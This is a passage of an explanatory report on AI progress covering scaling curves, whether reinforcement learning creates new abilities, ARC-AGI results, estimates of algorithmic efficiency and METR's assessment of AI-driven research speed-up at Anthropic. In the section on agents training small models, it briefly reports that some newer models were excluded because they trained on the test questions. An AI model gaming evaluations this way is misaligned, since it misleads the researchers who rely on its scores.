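| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

(Four of Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors.)

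Koplow and colleagues tested whether code helps simply because writing a program improves a model's reasoning. They let two smaller models solve a step with code, left the working program and its output in view, and then asked for the next step without letting them run anything. Accuracy was 0.4 percent or less, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer made no difference, so the benefit came from running the program.

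Apple's team deliberately excluded tools. They argue that a mathematics teacher doesn't let students use software to do integrals, because the aim is to see whether they understand. That is a fair reason if we want to know what happens inside the model. But if we judge reasoning by its results, a model that writes and runs its own program has solved the problem. Most forecasts concern systems that can do this, so failures that disappear once the model can run code should count for little in them. These failures matter more for problems that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

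### What a larger model buys

None of these experiments isolates the effect of size, because new models are also trained differently from old ones. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate the much larger R1. Each model had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets match, determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given place in a list. The lists had 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples of each length.

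Success fell roughly exponentially with length, following this formula:

p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the length of the list, "start" is the success rate on the shortest lists, "floor" is the rate on very long ones, and ν is the length over which success decays. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. If the start is 100 percent and the floor zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 percent of the time, and the largest about 76 percent. This is the same curve as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. The error rate per number falls from about 3.8 percent in the smallest model to 0.3 percent in the largest.

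For addition, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the size of the model therefore stretches the manageable list by about 61 percent, and a list ten times as long needs a model about 28 times as large. Laber and colleagues see this as a warning against naive scaling. The returns do diminish, but much more gently than in the timetable puzzle, where doubling the computing power made room for just one more lesson. (They look worse in terms of training compute. If the training text grows in step with the model, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, doubling the model takes four times the compute.)

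The larger models' correct answers were hardly shorter than those of the small models. Since each token takes more computation to produce in a larger model, each correct answer did too. Laber and colleagues suggest that the tasks may require a certain number of written steps, or that training rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones. If the second explanation is right, a change in training could shorten the answers and reduce the computation they need.

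Even here, the models differ in family as well as size. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models and the 70-billion-parameter one from Meta's Llama, so the difference in family may account for part of the apparent effect of size. All five also learned by imitating R1, and imitation may not scale the way training a large model directly does.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a larger model reasons differently or just makes fewer slips. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) examined the internal states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they generated more than 25,000 chains of thought. One measurement was the number of independent directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in those states. For legal questions, this number fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one, and the large model's chains followed more similar paths. In mathematics it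 was 501 in both models, and in science it barely changed, from 237 to 235. Programming problems formed more distinct clusters in the larger model.

Anderson concludes that scale reorganises reasoning in some subjects and leaves it unchanged in others. This hypothesis is interesting, but it rests on only two models, and they come from different releases of Llama (3 and 3.1). The same value, 501, appears three times, which may mean that the method had reached its maximum. A model could also get better at mathematics without its states becoming any simpler, so unchanged internal geometry doesn't mean unchanged ability.

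### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Pachocki thinks reinforcement learning elicits abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. If so, better base models are the only way to get new abilities, whereas if reinforcement learning creates them, developers have a second way. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In practice they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one:

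pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20 percent and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent.

Suppose a test has three problems, and training changes the chance of solving each one like this:

| Problem | Base model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 100 attempts | Trained model, 100 attempts |
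|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 5% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Average | 32% | 62% | nearly 100% | 67% |

A user who asks once would much prefer the trained model. But it solves only two of the three problems no matter how many attempts it gets, while the base model can solve all three.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found something similar in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) summarises their results as showing that trained models did better than base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up or overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limits of what the trained model can do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the trained models' losses to problems that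 the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one way of answering them, which may not be the way that sometimes worked.

Ordinary reinforcement learning might not take a model beyond what its base model can do, because when every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues for a curriculum in which the model works up from problems it can sometimes solve to ones it couldn't solve before. On this account, the obstacle is the choice of problems rather than reinforcement learning itself.

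Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have about a 63 percent chance of including the right one. And a correct attempt among a thousand wrong ones is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Lucky guesses are very unlikely on Apple's puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that when ordinary and reasoning models could use the same number of tokens, the ordinary models nearly matched the reasoning models on MATH-500, an older set of competition mathematics problems, but the reasoning models still did better on medium-hard puzzles.

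Other experiments found direct evidence of new abilities after training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project's argument that sufficiently long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* built families of artificial problems that require unfamiliar strategies, and its staged training brought a model to a perfect score on one family.

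*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle that called for the pattern A/B + C or a longer version of it. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model could write this pattern but very rarely used it where it was needed, even with 512 times the usual number of attempts. After training on the other puzzles, it used the pattern correctly, first in puzzles with three numbers and then in puzzles with four. By contrast, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate skills on data structures was not enough for models to learn to combine them. They also needed to practise on tasks that combined the skills.

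The latest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), compares rival explanations on one pair of models by intervening in the base model's work on hard competition problems. It concludes that reinforcement learning (RL) adds a few decisions the base model would not make.

This may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose solving a problem requires five correct decisions, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises each rate to 90 percent, the model will solve it 59 percent of the time. One researcher can correctly say that the base model could already produce the solution, and another that it couldn't do so in a reasonable number of attempts. If a breakthrough has to make possible what the old method could not do with feasible resources, the second description is the relevant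 one, and reinforcement learning did add something in this example. It is less clear how often it does so on a large scale.

### More effort on the same plan

Extra inference compute might help a model find a better approach, or just carry out its current one more carefully. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had 10 hours on a single chip to train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. They collected 1,338 runs by three agent systems and noted each time an agent changed its strategy, meaning its training algorithm, source of data or sequence of training stages.

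The agents built working pipelines, repaired bugs and improved the small model on every benchmark. But only 74 of 3,557 changes from one training run to the next, or 2.1 percent, altered the strategy. The initial strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by retraining all of the model's parameters, and Codex CLI by adjusting only a small number.

Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code more help, including a journal of its experiments, a library of training techniques and a second agent to assess its results. With this help, it used several times as many tokens and got better scores. On AIME 2025, it used about 14 million extra tokens and got one more answer right, which could have been luck. It adopted all 22 of the assessor's suggestions for carrying out its current strategy better, but none of the 21 for changing it. When a person told it to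 switch strategy halfway through, it was able to do so, and scored up to 17 percentage points higher than when it continued on its own with the same remaining budget.

These results matter to anyone who expects automated researchers to supply the missing ideas, although choosing among known training methods is much less ambitious than inventing one. The experiments with extra help ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times per setting. Lim and colleagues had also tried newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but excluded them because their results varied too much or because the models trained on the test questions.

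### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well machines handle unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models made little progress for years. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o, released four years later and far more capable in most ways, scored about 5 percent. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with about 170 times as much inference compute. These results are the strongest evidence in the series against scaling pretraining alone.

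ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It used similar grids with harder rules, and the reasoning models of the time scored in the low single digits. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the first test and 90.4 percent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Raising the model's effort setting from high to maximum added only two points on the second test and nothing on the first.

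ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reviewed 160 of their games. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* finds that Opus tends to settle on a theory too soon and act on it even when it is wrong. GPT-5.5 more often finds the right idea but doesn't turn it into a plan. In one game it identified that a figure moved like a mirror image, but then suggested that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

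In July, Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model rewrote tasks in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. By then, models had solved 6 of the 25 public games.

Each new ARC test stayed hard for models for less time than the one before, which is evidence against treating a low score as a lasting limit. But the designers have kept finding puzzles that people can solve and the best models of the day can't. Developers don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from size, new training methods or practice on similar puzzles.

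### From small and old models to the frontier

Researchers outside the large companies mostly experiment on small open models, and even the commercial models they test are often out of date by the time they publish. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such results can age. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus. When newer models were given 50 in October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44 percent. The newer models also solved 12 to 26 percent of large mazes, on which the April models had scored zero. The two rounds used different numbers of puzzles and perhaps different settings, so the comparison is rough, but those differences are unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 68 percent.

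Davis and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to write down a finished Sudoku at once, without intermediate steps. It solved 99 percent of puzzles with one blank square, 56 percent with 16 and 9 percent with 32, but none of the very hard ones, which have about 56 blanks. With 32 tries per puzzle, it solved 72 percent of those with 16 blanks and 16 percent of those with 32, but still none of the very hard ones. These results come from a small model that wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning, so they don't show that language models in general can't solve hard Sudokus.

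Davis and colleagues' own system has 800,000 parameters and solved 99.999 percent of the same kind of puzzle, at a tiny fraction of the cost. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each square. A small transformer repeatedly crosses some off, and the system guesses when it gets stuck and starts again when it meets a contradiction. This result supports building some logic into a network, but a version for a snowflake-shaped Sudoku, trained on puzzles of up to 36 squares, solved only half of the hard ones with up to 60.

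Small models can be a better guide to the general pattern of a failure than to the depth at which larger models fail. In the hidden-formula test, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters had fallen almost to chance by 31 known terms. The frontier models did well at 15 terms and failed at 127. Both the small model and the frontier models recovered when they could run code. The small model's results correctly indicated that accuracy would fall with depth and that running code would help, but they could not have shown how far the frontier models would get.

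Extending a curve fitted to small models is riskier. If ν keeps growing at the rate Laber and colleagues found, a trillion-parameter model in the same family should handle lists of about 2,300 numbers before its success falls as much as the 70-billion-parameter model's does at 364. But trillion-parameter models in 2026 have also been better trained, so a better result wouldn't show that the estimate based on size alone was too low, and a worse one could have several causes.

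Successes in reinforcement learning experiments are more likely to hold for frontier models than failures are. The Countdown experiment shows that training can teach even a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use a pattern that its base model hardly ever applied correctly. When a trained model fails to go beyond its base model, the cause may be a short training run or badly chosen problems, and the large companies can afford to change both.

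## How much recent progress came from computing power and how much from methods

Researchers compare existing models to estimate how much computing power better methods have saved. A direct test would require training a frontier model twice, once with more computing power and once with better methods, and nobody outside the large companies can afford that.

They express the saving as a multiple. If an old method takes 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model, and a new method takes 10^24 to train an equally good one, the new method is three times as efficient. Multiplying this gain by the computing power actually used gives the effective compute:

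effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for example, developers could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute if they had divided it better between model size and training text. The better division would therefore have increased effective compute about fourfold. Better data also counts as a better method here, because it lets developers reach the same ability with less compute.

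Suppose that each year developers use 4.5 times as much training compute, slightly more than the fourfold growth of recent years, and their methods become 6 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 27-fold a year (4.5 × 6). Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms give their shares of the growth. The base-10 logarithms are 0.65 for compute and 0.78 for methods, which add up to 1.43, so methods supply about 54 percent of the growth.

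| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 13.5 times | 42% |
| 6 times | 27 times | 54% |
| 10 times | 45 times | 60% |
| 20 times | 90 times | 67% |

So even a wide range of estimates for yearly efficiency gains, from 3 to 20 times, only moves the share of progress from methods from about two fifths to two thirds. The gains in the SAT experiment were harder to divide, because about half of them appeared only when new solvers ran on the new computer. The formula for effective compute avoids this overlap only by assuming that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

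### Estimates from threefold to twentyfold a year

A newsletter post from Epoch AI collects the main estimates. The oldest, from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues, covers only pretraining. Three estimates from 2025 include some of the gains from later training. They are by Ho and colleagues, by Aaron Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Stated range |
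|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main approach | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, two other approaches | 10 and 20 times | 2 to 400 and 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 times measured, 20 as an overall guess | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Estimates also depend on the approach. One approach picks a level of ability and compares how much compute successive models needed to reach it. There are only a few models at each level, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month would raise efficiency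 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

The other approach fits a statistical model to compute, ability and release date together. This makes better use of the data but needs more assumptions. An earlier paper by the newsletter writer assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

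The estimates also mix two questions. One is how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls, which helps predict how soon a small company can match today's best model. The other is how much further a company with no better model to copy can get with the same compute, which matters for forecasting the best model itself. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, helps enormously with catching up but much less with going further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, but this apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Scher's 16-fold estimate is best read as a rate of catching up. Distillation can't fully explain the estimates, however, because some of these studies tried to exclude distilled models and still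 found very fast progress.

The estimates also overstate progress because developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and understate it because none fully covers reinforcement learning, for which there is too little public data on compute use. One 2025 estimate puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics, not counting the extra compute their longer answers require.

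The newsletter writer's best guess is a tenfold gain per year for all training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from one day to the next. The data probably don't support anything more precise than a severalfold gain per year.

### Two ideas that gain value with scale

If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But both models are transformers, and the differences between their designs look far too small to explain such a factor.

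Hans Gundlach and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the language networks they replaced, at different amounts of training compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues up to 10^23 operations, the total efficiency gain is more than 20,000-fold. Most of this comes from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and text. The other refinements they studied added little, and their savings did not grow with scale.

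Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how the value of an idea can grow in this way. If we scale up from Gopher, dividing each increase in compute as Kaplan and colleagues earlier advised, we can calculate at each size how much less compute a proper division would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Training compute | Efficiency gain from dividing it properly |
|---|---|
| A hundredth of Gopher's | 1.3 times |
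| Gopher's | 4 times |
| A hundred times Gopher's | 23 times |

Under the old advice, a growing model has less and less text for its size. When models were small this cost almost nothing, which is one reason *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives for why researchers took until 2022 to correct it. (The figure of 23 is rough, because it stretches the formula well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to.)

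This makes it impossible to divide progress cleanly between compute and methods. Compute rose 30-fold between Gundlach and colleagues' two measurements, and the transformer's advantage rose about fourfold, from 6.3 to 26, so effective compute grew about 124-fold. The extra factor of four could count as progress in methods, because an LSTM wouldn't have delivered it, and methods would then account for 29 percent of the growth. It could equally count as scaling, because nobody changed the method between the two measurements, and methods would then account for none of the growth.

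Estimates based on past models implicitly rely on the first view. The blog post describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made the transformers larger until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold over those seven years, the usual approach would show methods improving by about 39 percent a year, even though nobody had invented a new method since 2018.

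This result supports both sides of the dispute about new ideas. Very few ideas produced most of the gains, and only because companies kept adding compute. But without those ideas, the added compute would have improved models much less. If the extrapolation is right, matching a transformer trained with 10^23 operations would take about 2 × 10^27 operations with an LSTM and the old advice on model size. Josh You expected the first pretraining run of half that size in 2027. By this reckoning, the transformer was a conceptual breakthrough, because the LSTM could not have matched it at a feasible cost.

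The extrapolation is very long, however. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, a millionth of the scale for which the paper draws its conclusion. The paper also estimates a gain of only 2.23 times a year, much less than most other estimates, and takes its figure for improvements in data from earlier studies. Those improvements probably account for some of the difference.

### Data, tuning and double counting

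The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter their text heavily, use stronger models to write more of it, and pay experts to produce examples and exercises. Surge AI, one of the firms that supply such data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, better data explains the most recent progress more convincingly than scale does, since abilities improved in the year before publication without much growth in training compute.

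If Millidge is right, "methods" is a misleading name for much of what the estimates measure. A company can buy better data roughly as it buys chips, with no new principle and often no new algorithm. Better data still raises efficiency, but it doesn't fit well under either scaling or new ideas.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to separate the sources in one small case. Nanochat, a model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. The post suggests this breakdown:

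| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software better tuned to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total improvement, a factor of 600, was measured. The writer, who admits having no experience training language models, chose plausible individual factors that multiply to that total. Both models are also tiny by current standards, so gains that grow with scale would barely show up. Still, the example makes it believable that learning algorithms accounted for a minority of the improvement, and data for at least as much as the algorithms.

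The writer is more sceptical of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would come to about 16,000-fold, which the writer considers "nuts" for transformers alone, though Amodei may have meant only the current rate. The writer suspects that some of this counts the same gain twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their full speed. The company buys many more, and congestion in the connections between them cuts that to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60. They may reasonably call that a 1.5-fold improvement, but multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips would overstate the total gain, because each chip is only back to its original speed.

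### The laboratories' own records

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its 2026 models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining, except in GPT-4.5.

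The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay the same while the model improves. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about scaling, also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

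Anthropic responded with its own curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and compares it with a capability index to show how much it leaves out.

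The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both use a statistical technique from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. A model earns more for succeeding on a hard benchmark, and the models need not all have taken the same tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

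| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

With almost no change in loss, the reasoning models gained 15.5 and then 22 points over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss but no chain of thought, gained 10. Anthropic's own models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Comparing the losses of the two companies would mean little, because each measures them on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes.)

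These figures are good evidence that lower loss was not the main source of progress in those years. They don't show that methods were the main source, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and o3 could have improved on o1 through better training, more of the same training, or both. They also don't refute Pachocki's view that later training draws out abilities learned in pretraining, since GPT-4.5 never went through training like o3's.

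Epoch AI's public index, which overlaps with Anthropic's data, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. However, Epoch AI dates the change in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was available. There are too few models at the top to date such a change to the month.

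Most of this speed-up seems to have come without faster growth in training compute. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains from reasoning models had largely not required larger training runs. In the first ten months of that year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 to 25 percent. *METR Time Horizons* describes the gains as "essentially for free", since developers could get them by using a fraction of their training compute for reinforcement learning, although users paid for the longer answers.

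The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 doesn't by itself show that scaling has returned, because better methods can also lower loss. By the Chinchilla formula, using six times as much compute removes about 24 percent of the loss above the floor, and a method that is six times as efficient produces the same curve. Because OpenAI measures its loss on its internal code, it could also lower the figure by training on more code and less of something else.

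Anthropic's compute figures are more informative. IT之家 reports Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese outlet 机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that these include models that advanced the frontier. A total of 10^26 operations is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, but only a tenth of what Josh You said GPT-5 would have needed in 2025 to stay on the earlier trend. At least one company therefore reached the frontier with training runs well below that trend, which is hard to explain unless its methods and data had improved a great deal. The figure covers only the final training runs, not the computing power Anthropic used to work out how to do them.

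### How much AI speeds up AI research

People have so far developed the better methods, but AI now does part of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development and takes part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The best outside evidence on what difference this makes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

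METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's broader judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speedup.

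Compute that keeps growing at the old rate still contributes to progress at the old rate, so only the speed-up needs another explanation. That speed-up is surprisingly large in terms of effective compute, which grew 27-fold a year in the earlier example. If the index rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, it needs growth of about 520-fold a year to rise 1.9 times as fast. If physical compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency has to grow about 116-fold instead of 6-fold. At METR's lower speed-up figure of 1.3, efficiency would have to grow 16-fold, which is easier to believe.

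Reinforcement learning raises scores on checkable tasks more directly than pretraining does, so the 116-fold gain in a year probably means that each point on the index now takes less computing power to reach, rather than that efficiency in general has improved that much. METR warns that the index favours checkable tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if automation has gone further than its data show.

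METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the old speed is 1 and the new speed is 1.9, AI assistance adds about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes add 0.18. On these figures, AI assistance is responsible for a little under two fifths of Anthropic's current rate of progress. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

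Anthropic's researchers direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity differs from the company's. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because if coding takes up half of a job and AI makes it 8 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used economic models to argue that the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merged per day implies that researchers' output more than doubled, though he notes that colleagues disagree.

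Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap. The missing evidence is a serious gap because it concerns how much of the speed-up came from compute and how much from methods. METR's headline figure also depends on newer, unreleased models, which is why it is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 given in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

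METR does not take payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also contradicted Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's findings are therefore more credible than the companies' own statements, but its conclusions about causes still rest more on judgement than on evidence a reader can verify.

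Finding better methods with AI assistance also takes computing power. Anthropic has monitored more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Their computation isn't included in any model's training compute, so if they find a better training method, the whole gain usually counts as progress in methods. The same applies to the computing power used in experiments. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a company needs a lot of chips to find out which ideas work.

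OpenAI's post gives AI less of the credit, ranking automation behind research and investment in compute as a cause of the company's faster pretraining progress in 2026, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This need not contradict METR, because OpenAI is describing pretraining, whereas METR's index also reflects reinforcement learning, where a model's help with coding and running experiments may produce results sooner. The two companies may also differ in how far they have automated their research.

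## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

An open mathematical problem is about the hardest test of reasoning we can give a machine. The model can't have memorised the solution, because nobody had one, and a single wrong step can invalidate a proof of any length. Mathematicians can also identify which ideas in a finished proof were already known. So for each result we can ask whether it came from more computing power, known methods or a new concept.

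### From school sums to open problems

In 2021 an early OpenAI model scored 55 percent on a test of simple word problems, while a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 percent. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that the researchers were elated. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants get two days to write proofs for six problems. Scientific American describes OpenAI's system as a general-purpose reasoning model.

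Olympiad problems have known solutions, so research problems were the next step. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten problems that leading experts had set from their own fields, and judged at least five of the proofs probably correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May a model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten more results followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, they would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's public prices. People wrote up those arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a proof-checking language.

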